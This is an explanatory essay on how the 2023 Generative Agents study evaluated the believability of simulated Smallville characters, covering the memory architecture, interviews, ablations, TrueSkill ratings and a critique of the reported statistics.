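# How Joon Sung Park evaluated believability in the Generative Agents study

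## What was Park trying to measure?

Generative agents are simulated characters whose behaviour comes from a language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text) combined with stored memories, reflections and plans. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Joon Sung Park and five colleagues built 25 of them, let them live for two simulated days in a game-like town called Smallville, and tested whether people found their behaviour believable. Park, the first author, was then a graduate student in computer science at Stanford University. He worked with Joseph O'Brien, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein at Stanford, and Carrie Cai and Meredith Ringel Morris at Google. They presented the work in October 2023 at UIST, a conference on user interfaces, which reflects their interest in creating characters that a person could watch, talk to and take seriously.

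Smallville resembles The Sims, a computer game about the daily lives of simulated households. It has a cafe, a bar, a park, a school, a college dorm, houses and shops. Park and his colleagues wrote a one-paragraph fictional biography for each resident. In his, John Lin is a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people. His wife teaches at a college and his son studies music theory. The biography also describes his neighbours, including some he knows by name but has never met. The software splits the paragraph at its semicolons and stores each piece as one of John's first memories. Besides these memories, John starts with little more than a map of the places he ought to know.

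From there, the model produces a sentence for every agent at each time step, such as "Isabella Rodriguez is writing in her journal", and the software turns the sentence into movement on the screen. Agents who meet may stop and talk. If a user sets the state of Isabella's stove to "burning", she turns it off and makes her breakfast again. The authors used gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, because OpenAI was still offering programming access to GPT-4 by invitation only. Simulating two days in Smallville took several real days and cost thousands of dollars in model fees.

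Park and colleagues use verbs like "decides" and "remembers" for their agents throughout the paper, and explain in a footnote that these are shorthand. They compare the agents to animated Disney characters, whose behaviour creates a sense of believability but does "not imply genuine agency".

### Memory, reflection and planning

A language model can produce a plausible action for a single moment without special help. Keeping a character coherent over days is harder because its history grows too long for the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Even when the history fits, irrelevant parts of it can distract the model. To address this, Park and his colleagues built the memory stream, a time-stamped record in plain language of everything that has happened to an agent. Its basic entries are observations, which are events the agent perceived directly, such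 as Isabella setting out the pastries, Maria Lopez studying for a chemistry test over coffee, or the refrigerator being empty.

Before an agent acts or speaks, the software picks out the memories that seem to matter and passes only those to the model. It ranks them by adding three numbers:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The formula adds recency, importance and relevance, each multiplied by a weight that Park's team set to 1. Recency shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the agent last retrieved the memory, so a memory left alone for a full day keeps about 89% of its raw value. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the memory forms. For example, cleaning up the room gets a 2, and asking your crush out on a date gets an 8. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the agent's current situation. The software turns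 both texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and takes the cosine of the angle between them. It then rescales all three measures to run from 0 to 1 before adding them, so even the slow decay in recency can separate a fresh memory from an old one.

An agent can therefore have a complete record of its past and still answer questions about it wrongly, because memories it doesn't retrieve have no influence on the reply.

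Observations alone also leave an agent rather shallow. Park and colleagues illustrate this with Klaus Mueller, a sociology student writing a paper on gentrification. When a user asks Klaus to name one person he would like to spend an hour with, and he has only observations to draw on, he picks his dorm neighbour Wolfgang, who appears in them most often. But the two only pass each other in the corridor. Klaus lacks a reflection, a general conclusion that an agent draws from its memories and stores as a new memory.

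The software generates reflections when the importance ratings of an agent's latest observations add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. It prompts the model with the agent's 100 most recent records to produce the three most salient questions that could be answered from them. It retrieves memories for each question, then prompts the model for five insights, each with the numbers of the records that support it. One such insight is that Klaus is dedicated to his research, and later reflections can build on it. With reflections available, Klaus recognises that Maria cares about her research as he does about his, and he picks her instead of Wolfgang.

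Klaus is fictional, so no fact settles whether he would rather see Maria. Park and his coauthors call that answer "more desirable", and it is, in the sense that it fits how Klaus has been spending his days. In a sample interview in an appendix, Klaus answers a similar question with a third name, Ayesha Khan, and gives a similar reason, that they had discussed their research projects. Either answer would be acceptable, and since there is no answer key for such a character, somebody has to judge what he says.

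Klaus also illustrates why agents need plans. If the model is given his background and the time of day and asked what he does next, it has him eat lunch at 12 pm, again at 12:30 and again at 1 pm. Each answer is sensible for the time of day, but Park and his coauthors write, "Optimizing for believability in the moment sacrifices believability over time". A plan is a stored sequence of intended actions, each with a place, a starting time and a duration. The model first sketches the day in five to eight pieces, then divides these into hours and the hours into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. It can redo the rest of the plan when something unexpected happens. With a plan, Klaus has lunch at Hobbs Cafe at noon, works on his paper in the library at one and goes for a walk in the park at three.

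An observer who saw only the last of Klaus's three lunches, at one o'clock, would find nothing odd, but one who had also seen him eat at noon would stop believing in him. Believability in this study therefore has to mean how far an observer who knows a character's history finds the behaviour convincing as that of a living person with that history.

These anecdotes were chosen to explain a design and do not show how much each part contributes. To measure that, Park and his colleagues used ablation, which means removing part of a system to see how much performance depends on it. They interviewed the agents with different parts of the memory stream switched off and asked people to rank the answers.

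### Where believability comes from

The idea of believability came from animation. Frank Thomas and Ollie Johnston, two of Disney's early animators, opened their 1981 book on the studio's work by describing "drawings that appear to think and make decisions and act of their own volition", which they said create the illusion of life. Joseph Bates, who led the Oz project, a research group on interactive stories at Carnegie Mellon University, quoted the passage in his 1994 paper *The Role of Emotion in Believable Agents* and brought the idea to artificial intelligence. He defined a believable character as one that "provides the illusion of life, and thus permits the audience's suspension of disbelief", whether or not the character is honest or reliable. Bates argued that a central requirement for believability is emotion, expressed clearly and at the right moment.

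His student Loyall (1997), in *Believable Agents*, distinguished believability from realism and from intelligence. Disney's animators thought audiences would not accept real deer as characters in *Bambi*, so they drew deer as people imagine them. The hunter Elmer Fudd would be a worse character if he were clever. Mateas (1999), another student, gave Bugs Bunny as an example of a believable but unrealistic character in *An Oz-Centric Review of Interactive Drama and Believable Agents*. He wrote that artificial intelligence research tries to measure success objectively, for instance by counting the problems a program solves, whereas a believable agent succeeds if its audience finds it believable. He therefore thought it made no sense to evaluate characters independently of an audience.

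Researchers had long wanted to create believable characters but lacked the means. Most game characters followed rules that a programmer had written by hand, and no programmer can write rules for everything that might happen in an open world. Programs that learned their own behaviour did very well at competitive games such as StarCraft, where winning gives a clear signal to learn from, but believable everyday behaviour offers no such signal. In *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Park says that researchers had given up on the goal as too difficult about ten years earlier. Language models made it worth trying again because they had learned from a great deal of writing about how people behave.

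Park and colleagues took the criterion from this tradition and cited Bates for it. Park (2024) traced the same line from the animators through Bates to his own work in the lecture *Believability vs. Accuracy*. But they followed Bates only loosely. Bates put emotion at the centre, while the Smallville architecture has no component for emotion. The closest is the importance rating, where the model is prompted to rate how "poignant" a memory is. The Oz group also prized caricature and strong personality, whereas the 2023 paper is about believable proxies of *human* behaviour. Park and colleagues wanted agents that behave like ordinary people, who get up, go to work, remember whom they met and turn up to a party on the right day.

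Believability was a reasonable goal for most of the uses Park and colleagues had in mind. A game player needs characters who remember earlier meetings and respond sensibly, and it does not matter whether a real shopkeeper would do the same. Someone rehearsing a job interview or a painful conversation needs a partner convincing enough to practise on. Prototyping is a harder case. Park and colleagues suggested that the designer of an online forum could fill it with generative agents to see what goes wrong before real users arrive. Park told Stanford HAI that this sort of use, and social science generally, interested him more than games did. Plausible behaviour is enough for a designer who wants an early list of things that might happen, but finding out whether a new moderation rule will reduce abuse requires knowing what real users would do, and a convincing character may be misleading about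 that. Park and colleagues wrote that generative agents should never be a substitute for real human input, and recommended them for the early stages of design and for testing theories that are difficult or risky to test on people.

### Three different questions

Believability is thus easy to confuse with faithfulness to the agent's own recorded history, and with accuracy, meaning how closely a simulation reproduces what real people say or do.

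An exchange from Smallville shows the difference between them. A user posing as a news reporter asks John Lin who is running for office. John replies that he has been discussing the candidate Sam Moore with his friends Yuriko and Tom, and that they have all agreed to vote for Sam because they like his platform. This is entirely convincing as small-town talk. Yet in another conversation in the paper, Tom tells Isabella that he doesn't like Sam and thinks he is out of touch with the community. The two exchanges may come from different runs of the simulation, Tom may have changed his mind or told different people different things, or John's reply may be false. Nobody can tell from how the reply sounds whether it is true, so one would have to search the memory streams for the conversation John describes.

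Even if the search turned it up, the question of accuracy would remain. Only evidence about real voters, not Smallville's records, could show whether shopkeepers in real towns decide how to vote by talking to a colleague and a neighbour, and whether they agree as readily as John's friends did.

A reply can also be faithful to the record without being believable, such as when a man gets every fact right but speaks too formally to his family. Park and colleagues noticed that their agents' conversation could feel overly formal, probably because of how OpenAI had trained the underlying model to follow instructions.

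Of the three, the authors chose believability as the dependent variable of their controlled evaluation, expecting it to change as they removed parts of the architecture. They checked faithfulness separately, for the narrower purpose of studying how news spread through the town. When an agent claimed to know about the election or Isabella's party, they searched its memory stream for the dialogue in which it had heard the news. They did not test accuracy. Park said in his lecture that the usual way to test it is to gather data about real people and see whether the simulation replicates them. No such data exist for invented characters such as John Lin and Klaus Mueller.

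## How did the interviews and rankings work?

At the end of the two simulated days, Park and colleagues asked the residents of Smallville 25 interview questions. They then had 100 people compare the answers with those of weakened versions of the same agents and of human role-players. An agent has to find the right memories and combine them to answer well, so its answers give some indication of how well the architecture works.

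### The interview

The questions cover five abilities, with five questions for each. An appendix to the paper gives Klaus Mueller's answers to all of them.

The self-knowledge questions test whether an agent has a stable idea of who it is. Asked to introduce himself, the agent Klaus gives his name, age and college and describes his research on gentrification. When told to "describe your typical weekday schedule in broad strokes," he says he gets up at seven and goes to the library to work on his paper, with breaks for lunch at Hobbs Cafe and a walk in the park.

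The memory questions are about particular people and events. Klaus has heard that Sam Moore is considering running for mayor, and he knows that Isabella organised a Valentine's Day party. In two questions, the agent has to say who somebody is, with names drawn at random from the residents it has met. Klaus describes Wolfgang Schulz as a recent acquaintance who has given him great resources for his paper and invited him to lunch. The description is plausible but doesn't fit the earlier example, in which Klaus only passes Wolfgang in the corridor, and the lunch invitation may not be real. When asked in another question about a Kane Martinez, Klaus says he isn't sure who that is. Every agent seems to be asked about this same name, so the question looks like a check that agents don't claim to know strangers, though an agent with no memory could also pass it.

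To test planning, the interviewers ask what the agent will be doing, or will have just finished doing, at various times of day. Klaus says that at 1 pm he will have just finished lunch at Hobbs Cafe. Asked what he will have just finished at noon, he says he will be getting lunch, which doesn't quite answer the question. The two replies are still consistent, since they describe a single lunch.

The reaction questions describe an unexpected situation, such as "Your breakfast is burning! What would you do?" The agent Klaus said he would turn off the stove. Other questions involve an occupied bathroom, an empty refrigerator, a friend walking by and a fire in the street. Park and colleagues call this category a baseline of believable behaviour. An agent's history matters least here, since almost anyone would turn off the stove. Klaus gave an odder answer about the refrigerator, saying he would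 clean the kitchen before looking for food because the sink was full of dirty dishes.

Finally, the reflection questions require an agent to draw conclusions about itself and the people it has talked to most. For Ayesha Khan's birthday, Klaus would choose something that reflects their shared interests, like a book. He guesses that she would enjoy one about language, since she wrote her thesis on the language of Shakespeare's plays. Asked what inspires him most, he mentions his research but also local politics, medication development and mathematical patterns in nature, which sound more like the interests of several of his neighbours than those of a sociology student.

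Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Design Guideline for RPA Evaluation*, present this interview as a good example. They reviewed 122 papers on role-playing agents, which are language models instructed to behave like a particular person or kind of person, and sorted the papers' measures into seven types. They class the memory and planning questions as measures of internal consistency, the reflection questions as psychological measures, and the reaction questions as measures of "external alignment", or agreement with real human behaviour or judgement. They conclude that the interview's measures fit their guideline perfectly. But they based the guideline largely on what earlier studies measured most often, so the fit mainly shows that the Smallville interview measures what such studies usually measure. For the reaction questions, the only external standard was the evaluators' opinion.

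### Five sets of answers

Every question received five answers for the same agent. Four came from versions of the software with different amounts of access to the memory stream, and a person wrote the fifth.

| Condition | Observations | Plans | Reflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full architecture | yes | yes | yes |
| No reflection | yes | yes | no |
| No reflection or planning | yes | no | no |
| Fully ablated | no | no | no |
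| Crowdworker | a person studied the agent's life and answered in character | | |

Park and colleagues say that the fully ablated condition effectively represents the previous state of the art for agents built on language models. One of the works they cite for this is Park's earlier project on social simulacra, which used a language model to generate users for an online forum from short descriptions. The comparison did not include any of these earlier systems. In their place, the team used a simplified version of its own architecture.

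### What an evaluator did

An evaluator assigned Klaus, for example, watches a replay of his life in Smallville and can read everything in his memory stream. She then sees one randomly chosen question from each of the five categories, with the answers from all five conditions, and ranks the conditions from most to least believable.

The study used a within-subjects design, in which each evaluator ranked all five conditions for a single character. This meant that no condition could gain an advantage from having evaluators who were easier to convince or Smallville residents who led more interesting lives.

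The evaluators read answers to questions that the researchers had written, and could not follow up on replies that seemed doubtful. *LLMs Get a Life*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, incorrectly describes them as asking the agents questions themselves. Park later told his students that the evaluation was essentially a "behavioral Turing test". In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge questions a machine and a human in writing and tries to tell which is which. The Smallville evaluators instead ranked answers by believability and did not have to pick out the human. Unlike Turing's judge, they also had a record of the agent's life, on which the answers were supposed to be based.

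The evaluators had time to look up a suspicious claim or two in the memory stream, but hardly enough to check everything. A session took around 30 minutes, and they had 25 answers to read. The simulation's nominal speed is one game minute per second, so two full game days would last 48 minutes. The evaluators must therefore have watched the replay sped up or only in part.

Park and colleagues recruited the evaluators through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants, and paid them $15 an hour. All were adults in the United States who were fluent in English. There were 73 men, 25 women and 2 non-binary people, and the median age bracket was 25 to 34. Of these evaluators, 47 had at least a bachelor's degree, and 73 described themselves as Caucasian. Mateas argued that a character is believable only to a particular audience, so older people, or people in other countries, might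 have ranked the answers differently. For instance, the overly formal way in which the agents talk to their families may bother some audiences more than others.

The sample for each agent was also small, with about four evaluators on average. The 25 agents and 25 questions made 625 combinations, and 100 evaluators who each saw five questions could judge at most 500 of them, so nobody judged at least a fifth. The sample was large enough to compare the conditions across the whole town, but not to say whether Klaus is more believable than Isabella.

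### What the ablation can show

The four software conditions shared the same agents, questions and two days of memories, so a consistent difference between their ranks should come from what the language model could look up when it answered. This is why Park and colleagues describe their evaluation as establishing causal effects, and I think the description is fair for access to memories at interview time.

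The comparison shows less clearly how agents would have behaved in Smallville without one of the parts, because all of the parts had been active before the interviews. For example, Klaus had eaten lunch once because he planned his day, and his observations recorded that. When the researchers withheld his plans for the interview, he could still look up those observations. If he had lived without planning, he might have remembered eating lunch three times.

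The authors knew this and said the differences they measured probably understated the true ones. They could have run the town again for each condition, but the runs would have diverged. Klaus might have become friends with Ayesha in one run and never met her in another, so the evaluators would have been comparing answers about different lives.

Their argument is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that every difference is an underestimate. Separate runs would also have changed the record against which the evaluators judged the answers. An agent with a weaker architecture might have met fewer people and done less, and so had less to get wrong in an interview. Instead, the weakened agents had to answer questions about the fuller lives that the full architecture had produced.

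A further limit comes from the order in which the parts were taken away. Stanford HAI describes the researchers as removing them "sequentially": first reflection, then planning as well, then observation too. If V stands for how believable the evaluators find an agent with certain parts, the study measures three steps:

- Reflection: V(observations, plans, reflections) − V(observations, plans)
- Planning: V(observations, plans) − V(observations)
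- Observation: V(observations) − V(nothing)

The study tested four of the eight possible combinations of observations, plans and reflections. No agent had reflections without plans, and none had plans or reflections without observations.

The order of removal matters because the parts overlap. Suppose Klaus has a plan to eat at Hobbs Cafe at noon and an observation of himself eating there. Either is enough to answer a question about lunch. If the researchers remove the plan first, his answer stays correct and planning seems useless. When they then remove the observation, he can no longer answer correctly, so only observation seems to matter. If they reversed the order, only planning would seem to matter.

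The parts can also depend on each other, which has the reverse effect. A reflection that Klaus and Maria share a passion for research may be of little use to Klaus if he can't remember anything Maria has told him about her research. In that case, removing either part spoils the answer, so the loss of everything the two achieve together is attributed to the part removed first. The Smallville study always removed reflection first and observation last.

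According to the paper's abstract, the ablation demonstrates that observation, planning and reflection "each contribute critically" to believability. The design can test this directly only for reflection, which is removed from an otherwise complete agent. The planning step shows what plans add for an agent that already has no reflections, and the observation step shows what observations add for an agent that has no plans or reflections. To find out what a complete agent would lose without planning or without observation, the researchers would have had to remove each one alone, adding two more answers to rank for every question.

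### The human baseline

Park and colleagues added the crowdworker condition to test whether the architecture reached a basic level of competence. Ranking four versions of the same software only against each other couldn't show this, since the best of four poor versions would still come first. The researchers wrote that they did not intend this human baseline to capture the best that human experts could do.

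Park's team hired a different worker for each of the 25 agents. The worker watched a replay of that agent's life, looked through its memory stream and answered the interview questions in the agent's voice. Park then read each worker's description of a typical weekday to check that it was in coherent sentences and sounded like the agent. Four of the 25 sets of answers failed, and other workers wrote new ones.

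The check covered only one answer in 25, and a worker could pass it while getting the facts of the character's life wrong. The question was also one of the easier ones, because it asks about a routine rather than a particular conversation or relationship. About one worker in six failed even this check, so it seems likely that some of those who passed were careless elsewhere. The paper reports no check of the harder answers.

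Even a careful worker was at a disadvantage. The human contestant in a Turing test can answer as himself, but these workers had to learn a stranger's life from a replay, then remember or look up the details for 25 questions. The software retrieved relevant memories automatically each time. The contest was therefore partly a test of looking things up, which a computer does much better than a person doing a short paid task.

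The evaluators nevertheless found the workers' answers less believable than those of the full architecture. *LLMs Get a Life* raises the question of whether the agents exceeded human performance at acting human or the result reflects a limitation of the evaluation method.

I think the second explanation is much stronger, at least for the baseline. The agents did beat the crowdworkers, which is useful to know for a game designer who might otherwise hire such people to write dialogue. But the crowdworkers were strangers impersonating fictional characters at short notice. Beating them is little evidence of matching how believable people are when they talk about their own lives, which is what "human-level" would normally suggest. Park and colleagues acknowledge among the study's limitations that the crowdworkers were not a gold standard of maximal human performance. A skilled improviser with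 a few days to study Klaus, or the person who wrote his biography, would have been much harder to beat.

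## What did the scores show, and how strong are they?

The evaluators found the full architecture the most believable of the five conditions, and the ratings fell with each part of the memory stream that Park and colleagues withheld. The crowdworkers came fourth, ahead of only the fully ablated condition. The size of these differences is harder to judge because the researchers reported them in TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft researchers developed for video games. It uses ranked results to estimate each competitor's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate.

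### How TrueSkill works

*TrueSkill* (Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, 2006) builds on the Elo system, which chess players have used for decades. Under Elo, each player has a skill level but performs better or worse from game to game, and whoever performs better wins. A player's performances follow a bell curve centred on their skill. The larger the curve's width, β, the more often weaker players beat stronger ones.

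Elo gives each player a single number, while TrueSkill keeps both an estimate of the player's skill, μ, and the uncertainty of that estimate, σ. On Xbox Live, Microsoft's online gaming service, a new player started with a μ of 25 and a σ of 25/3, or about 8.3. After each game, TrueSkill raises the winner's μ and lowers the loser's, with larger changes if the result was surprising. σ shrinks as results come in. TrueSkill can also handle games in which several players finish in order, such as races, while Elo was designed for two players.

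In the Smallville study, the five conditions were the players and each evaluator's ranking was one game. After 100 games, Park and colleagues had these ratings:

| Condition | μ (σ) |
|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 (0.72) |
| No reflection | 26.88 (0.69) |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 (0.68) |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 (0.69) |
| Fully ablated | 21.21 (0.70) |

The ratings measure only how believable each condition was relative to the others. They average 25.3, close to TrueSkill's starting value, and would have averaged about the same even if none of the five sets of answers had been believable. For the same reason, the full architecture's rating of 29.89 is not comparable with a rating from a different study.

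TrueSkill also gives each condition one skill level, as if it were a single player. This is reasonable for the software, which produced every agent's answers in the same way. It suits the crowdworkers less well, because a different person wrote the answers for each agent, and some were surely better at it than others. Their rating of 22.95 is a kind of average over good and bad role-players, so the best of them may have done as well as the agents.

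### How often would each condition win?

A gap of 8.68 points between the full architecture and the fully ablated condition means little by itself, but TrueSkill's model makes it possible to convert the gap into a chance of winning. For two conditions A and B:

P(A outranks B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(2β² + σA² + σB²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. A distance of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 84% and 2 gives 98%. Under the square root, 2β² represents the luck in the two performances, and the other terms represent the uncertainty about the two ratings. Herbrich and colleagues give the formula for the simpler case in which the skills are known and only luck matters.

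Park and colleagues do not report which β they used. Their ratings are centred near the default starting value, so they probably kept the other defaults too, including a β of 25/6, or about 4.17. In that case 2β² is 34.72. Adding 0.52 and 0.49 for the uncertainty of the two ratings gives 35.73, whose square root is 5.98. Dividing 8.68 by 5.98 gives 1.45, and Φ(1.45) is about 0.93, so the full architecture would outrank the fully ablated condition for about 93 evaluators in 100.

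The same calculation for other pairs gives the following estimates, which come from the published ratings and do not appear in the paper:

| Higher-rated condition | Lower-rated condition | Gap in μ | Estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full architecture | Fully ablated | 8.68 | 93% |
| Full architecture | Crowdworkers | 6.94 | 88% |
| Full architecture | No reflection | 3.01 | 69% |
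| No reflection | No reflection or planning | 1.24 | 58% |
| No reflection or planning | Fully ablated | 4.43 | 77% |
| Crowdworkers | Fully ablated | 1.74 | 61% |

Statisticians call a figure of this kind a probability of superiority, and *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests* lists it among measures suited to ranked data. It is much easier to interpret than a difference in ratings. Giving the agents their observations made a large difference, adding plans to observations made little difference, and adding reflections to observations and plans made a moderate one. About 58 evaluators in 100 would prefer the answers with plans to those without, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that planning contributes "critically" to believability.

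Planning may still affect the agents' behavior in Smallville more than it affected their interview ratings, since all of them had plans during their two days there and the ratings cover only the interviews.

### The effect size

Park and colleagues report an effect size of d = 8.16, "or eight standard deviations", for the difference between the full architecture and the fully ablated condition. This would be an extremely large effect if d had its usual meaning here.

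Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual scores. If the men in some country are 14 cm taller than the women on average, and heights within each sex have a standard deviation of 7 cm, then d is 2. Measuring a million more people would give more precise estimates of the two averages, but d would stay at 2 because heights would vary as much as before.

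The σ in a TrueSkill rating measures how uncertain the rating is, not a spread of this kind, so dividing by it is like dividing the 14 cm by the margin of error in the two averages. The result grows as researchers collect more data, even if the thing they are measuring stays the same. On Xbox Live, the software limited this growth by adding a little uncertainty between games to allow for changes in players' skill. The Smallville study didn't need that allowance because the interview answers did not change. Without it, four times as many evaluators would have roughly halved σ and doubled d, even though the agents would have been no more believable.

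The published Cohen's d of 8.16 is also difficult to reproduce. Park and colleagues say they calculated it by treating each condition's skill as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The usual formula divides the gap of 8.68 by the pooled standard deviation of 0.71, which gives about 12.2. Dividing instead by the uncertainty of the difference between the two ratings, √(0.72² + 0.70²), gives about 8.6, which is closer but still doesn't match. The paper doesn't show the working.

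Dividing the gap by β would come closer to the ordinary meaning of d, since β measures how much a condition's performance varies between evaluators. With the default β, the effect is about 2.1 standard deviations, which is still very large for behavioural research and consistent with the 93% chance of winning. On the same scale, observation adds about 1.1 standard deviations, reflection 0.7 and planning 0.3.

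### The significance tests

The researchers tested the raw ranks separately from the TrueSkill ratings. They first used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which checks whether the average ranks of several groups differ more than chance would produce. The result was H(4) = 150.29, p < 0.001. They then used Dunn's test to compare the conditions two at a time. Five conditions make ten pairs, and with that many comparisons some may look significant by luck, so they applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction. This multiplies the smallest p-value by ten, the next smallest by nine and so on. They report that every pair differed significantly (p < 0.001) except the crowdworkers and the fully ablated condition.

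That exception is further evidence that the human baseline was weak. The crowdworkers could read the agent's whole memory stream, yet the evaluators' rankings did not clearly separate them from an agent with no access to it. The workers either made poor use of the memory stream or wrote in a way that the evaluators found unconvincing.

Kruskal-Wallis was the wrong test for this design. *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research* explains that the test is meant for independent groups, such as different patients receiving different treatments. In the Smallville study, every evaluator ranked all five conditions, so the ranks were not independent. For example, an evaluator who ranked the full architecture first could not rank any other condition first. The Friedman test, which uses the ranks within each person's list, is appropriate when the same people judge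 every condition.

Fortunately, the published H is enough to estimate what the Friedman test would have found. Suppose there were 100 complete rankings without ties. The average rank across the conditions must then be 3. Let S be the sum of the squared distances between each condition's mean rank and 3. Both statistics are multiples of S:

- Kruskal-Wallis: H = 49.9 × S
- Friedman: χ² = 40 × S

An H of 150.29 means S is about 3.01, which makes the Friedman statistic about 120. With five conditions, anything above 18.5 is significant at the 0.001 level. The mistake therefore doesn't change the main conclusion that the conditions differed in believability.

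The same S also measures how far the evaluators agreed. It would be 10 if they had all given the same ranking. Dividing the actual 3.01 by 10 gives Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no overall agreement to 1 for unanimity. A W of 0.30 is moderate, far from the near-unanimity that "eight standard deviations" suggests. It corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.29 between two evaluators' rankings. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because different evaluators saw different agents and questions. For example, losing reflections may have hurt Klaus's answers more than Isabella's.

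The Friedman estimate also provides a rough check on the win percentages. If the default β were exactly right, the percentages would imply a Friedman statistic of about 143, somewhat above the estimate of 120, so they are probably only a few points too high.

The comparisons between pairs are more troubling. Park and colleagues report that the 1.24-point gain from planning was significant but that the crowdworkers' 1.74-point lead over the fully ablated condition was not. Dunn's test divides the difference between two mean ranks by its standard error, which is the same for every pair when the groups are of equal size. So the gain from planning must have been larger than the crowdworkers' lead in mean ranks, although it was smaller in rating points.

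Mean ranks and TrueSkill ratings can disagree about which of two small gaps is larger. A mean rank counts every place in a ranking equally, whereas TrueSkill adjusts its ratings one game at a time, by an amount that depends on how surprising the result is. If Park's team left TrueSkill's allowance for changing skill switched on, later evaluators also counted for slightly more than earlier ones.

Another problem does not depend on TrueSkill. Dunn's test gives each pair a z-value, the difference in mean ranks divided by its standard error. With five groups of equal size, the squares of the ten z-values must add up to 2.5 × H, or about 376, so larger z-values for some pairs mean smaller ones for others.

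Consider the arrangement that makes it easiest for nine pairs to be significant. The crowdworkers and the fully ablated condition tie at the bottom, and the other three conditions rise above them in equal steps of size z. Four pairs are then one step apart, three pairs are two steps apart and two pairs are three steps apart:

4z² + 3(2z)² + 2(3z)² = 34z² = 376

This makes z about 3.32 and the two-sided p-value about 0.0009. Any other arrangement with those two conditions at the bottom makes the smallest step smaller and its p-value larger. The Holm-Bonferroni correction at least doubles that p-value, to about 0.002 or more. So if the team ran the standard two-sided test on equal groups, the nine pairs cannot all have had corrected p-values below 0.001. The team may have reported uncorrected values, run the test differently or made a mistake in one of the numbers.

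The difference between 0.001 and 0.002 could matter because the ratings suggest that the steps were very unequal, with the step for reflection more than twice as large as the step for planning. If the mean ranks followed the same pattern, planning would be the comparison most likely to lose its significance. The gap for planning is also small relative to the uncertainty of the ratings. It is only about 1.3 times the combined uncertainty of the two ratings involved, compared with about 3 times for reflection, and researchers usually want a factor of about 2 before they call a difference significant.

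The raw ranks would settle the matter. *Exact p-values for pairwise comparison of Friedman rank sums* (Eisinga, Heskes and colleagues, 2017) gives a method for comparing pairs of conditions when the same judges have ranked all of them, and anyone with the data could apply it to the 100 rankings. Park and colleagues do not appear to have released them. Their paper links to a demonstration and to the simulation code, and Stanford's page for the study has the paper, the software and a project page, but no dataset.

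There seems to be good evidence that observations and reflections made the interview answers more believable, but only weak evidence that plans did. This assessment may change once someone can check the ranks.

### What changed in the answers

To find out why some answers did better than others, Park labelled the responses sentence by sentence, then grouped the labels into broader themes. This is a common way of analysing interviews, and it depends on the labeller's judgement. Park did it alone, and the paper reports no check by a second reader. The examples he and his colleagues chose illustrate the differences between conditions, but they don't show how often those differences occurred.

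In one example, Abigail Chen, a 25-year-old animator, had met a painter called Rajiv Patel in Smallville. She denied knowing him when she had no access to her observations, but with access she called him "an incredible person" and mentioned his enthusiasm for projects involving poetry and artwork.

The fully ablated condition was bound to do badly on several interview questions because they ask about people and events in the agent's life. A language model that cannot look up Rajiv, for example, has no way to know who he is. The low rating partly reflects the researchers' choice of questions. More questions that can be answered without memories, such as what the agent would do if its breakfast were burning, would probably have narrowed the gap.

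The example for reflection is more informative, because the agent had the relevant memories in both conditions. Maria Lopez was asked what she might get Wolfgang Schulz for his birthday. Without reflections, she said she did not know what he liked, despite having talked to him many times. With reflections, she said he was interested in mathematical music composition and suggested books on the subject or special software.

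Maria's first answer is plausible on its own, since many real people don't know what to buy for a friend. It seems odd only to an evaluator who has seen how often she and Wolfgang talk. The information she needed was scattered across many conversations in her memory stream, and without reflections the software did not bring it together when she was asked about a present.

Park and colleagues describe no similar pair of answers for planning. An example would have helped, since plans improved the ratings so little. The difference may be small partly because plans overlap with observations, since an agent that remembers yesterday's lunch can guess where it will eat tomorrow.

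Scores for each type of question could test this explanation. Plans should help most when an agent is asked what it will be doing at ten the next morning, and hardly at all when it is asked how it would react to its breakfast burning. If so, the difference might be large on the planning questions even though it is small overall. But Park and colleagues published no scores by category, and may not have had any. They describe their data as 100 sets of ranks, one from each evaluator. If each evaluator read answers to all five types of question and then ranked the conditions once, the rankings cannot be separated by category.

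## What can a believability ranking miss?

A condition can come first in a ranking even if some of its answers are false, because it only has to be more convincing than the other four. Park and colleagues found that the full architecture sometimes failed to retrieve memories and sometimes embellished them.

Rajiv Patel had heard that Sam Moore was running for mayor. When asked about the election, he said, "I haven't been following the election too closely." The news was in his memory stream, but the software had not retrieved it. Tom gave a stranger answer about Isabella's Valentine's Day party. He wasn't sure there was a party, but he remembered that he needed to discuss the election with Isabella there, "if one is happening". The software had retrieved the memory of what he and Isabella planned to discuss at the party, but not the memory of hearing about it.

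An embellishment is a false detail that an agent adds to something it does remember. Isabella correctly said that Sam was running for office, then added that "he's going to make an announcement tomorrow", which she and Sam had never discussed. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as an economist who "authored Wealth of Nations". The language model had learned about the 18th-century economist in training and attributed his book to the Smallville resident with the same name.

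Rajiv's and Isabella's answers don't look odd the way Tom's and Yuriko's do. Plenty of real people ignore local politics, and the announcement makes Isabella sound like someone who keeps up with the news. An evaluator could have caught her only by searching her memory stream and finding no mention of the announcement. Park and colleagues don't report how often evaluators searched. When they didn't, an embellishment may even have improved an answer's rank, since specific answers often sound more convincing than vague ones.

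Nobody can work out an error rate from the rankings either, because an evaluator who noticed the detail Isabella made up and still preferred her answer to four worse ones would have produced the same ranking as one who noticed nothing.

### Checking claims against memories

Park and colleagues also ran a second evaluation, of the town as a whole. They measured how far news spread, how many agents got to know each other and how many came to the party, without having anyone judge believability.

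At the start, only Sam knew about his candidacy and only Isabella knew about her party. Two days later, eight agents knew about the candidacy and 13 about the party (12 in the first preprint). The researchers checked the agents' claims against their memory streams and found that no agent had made up its knowledge.

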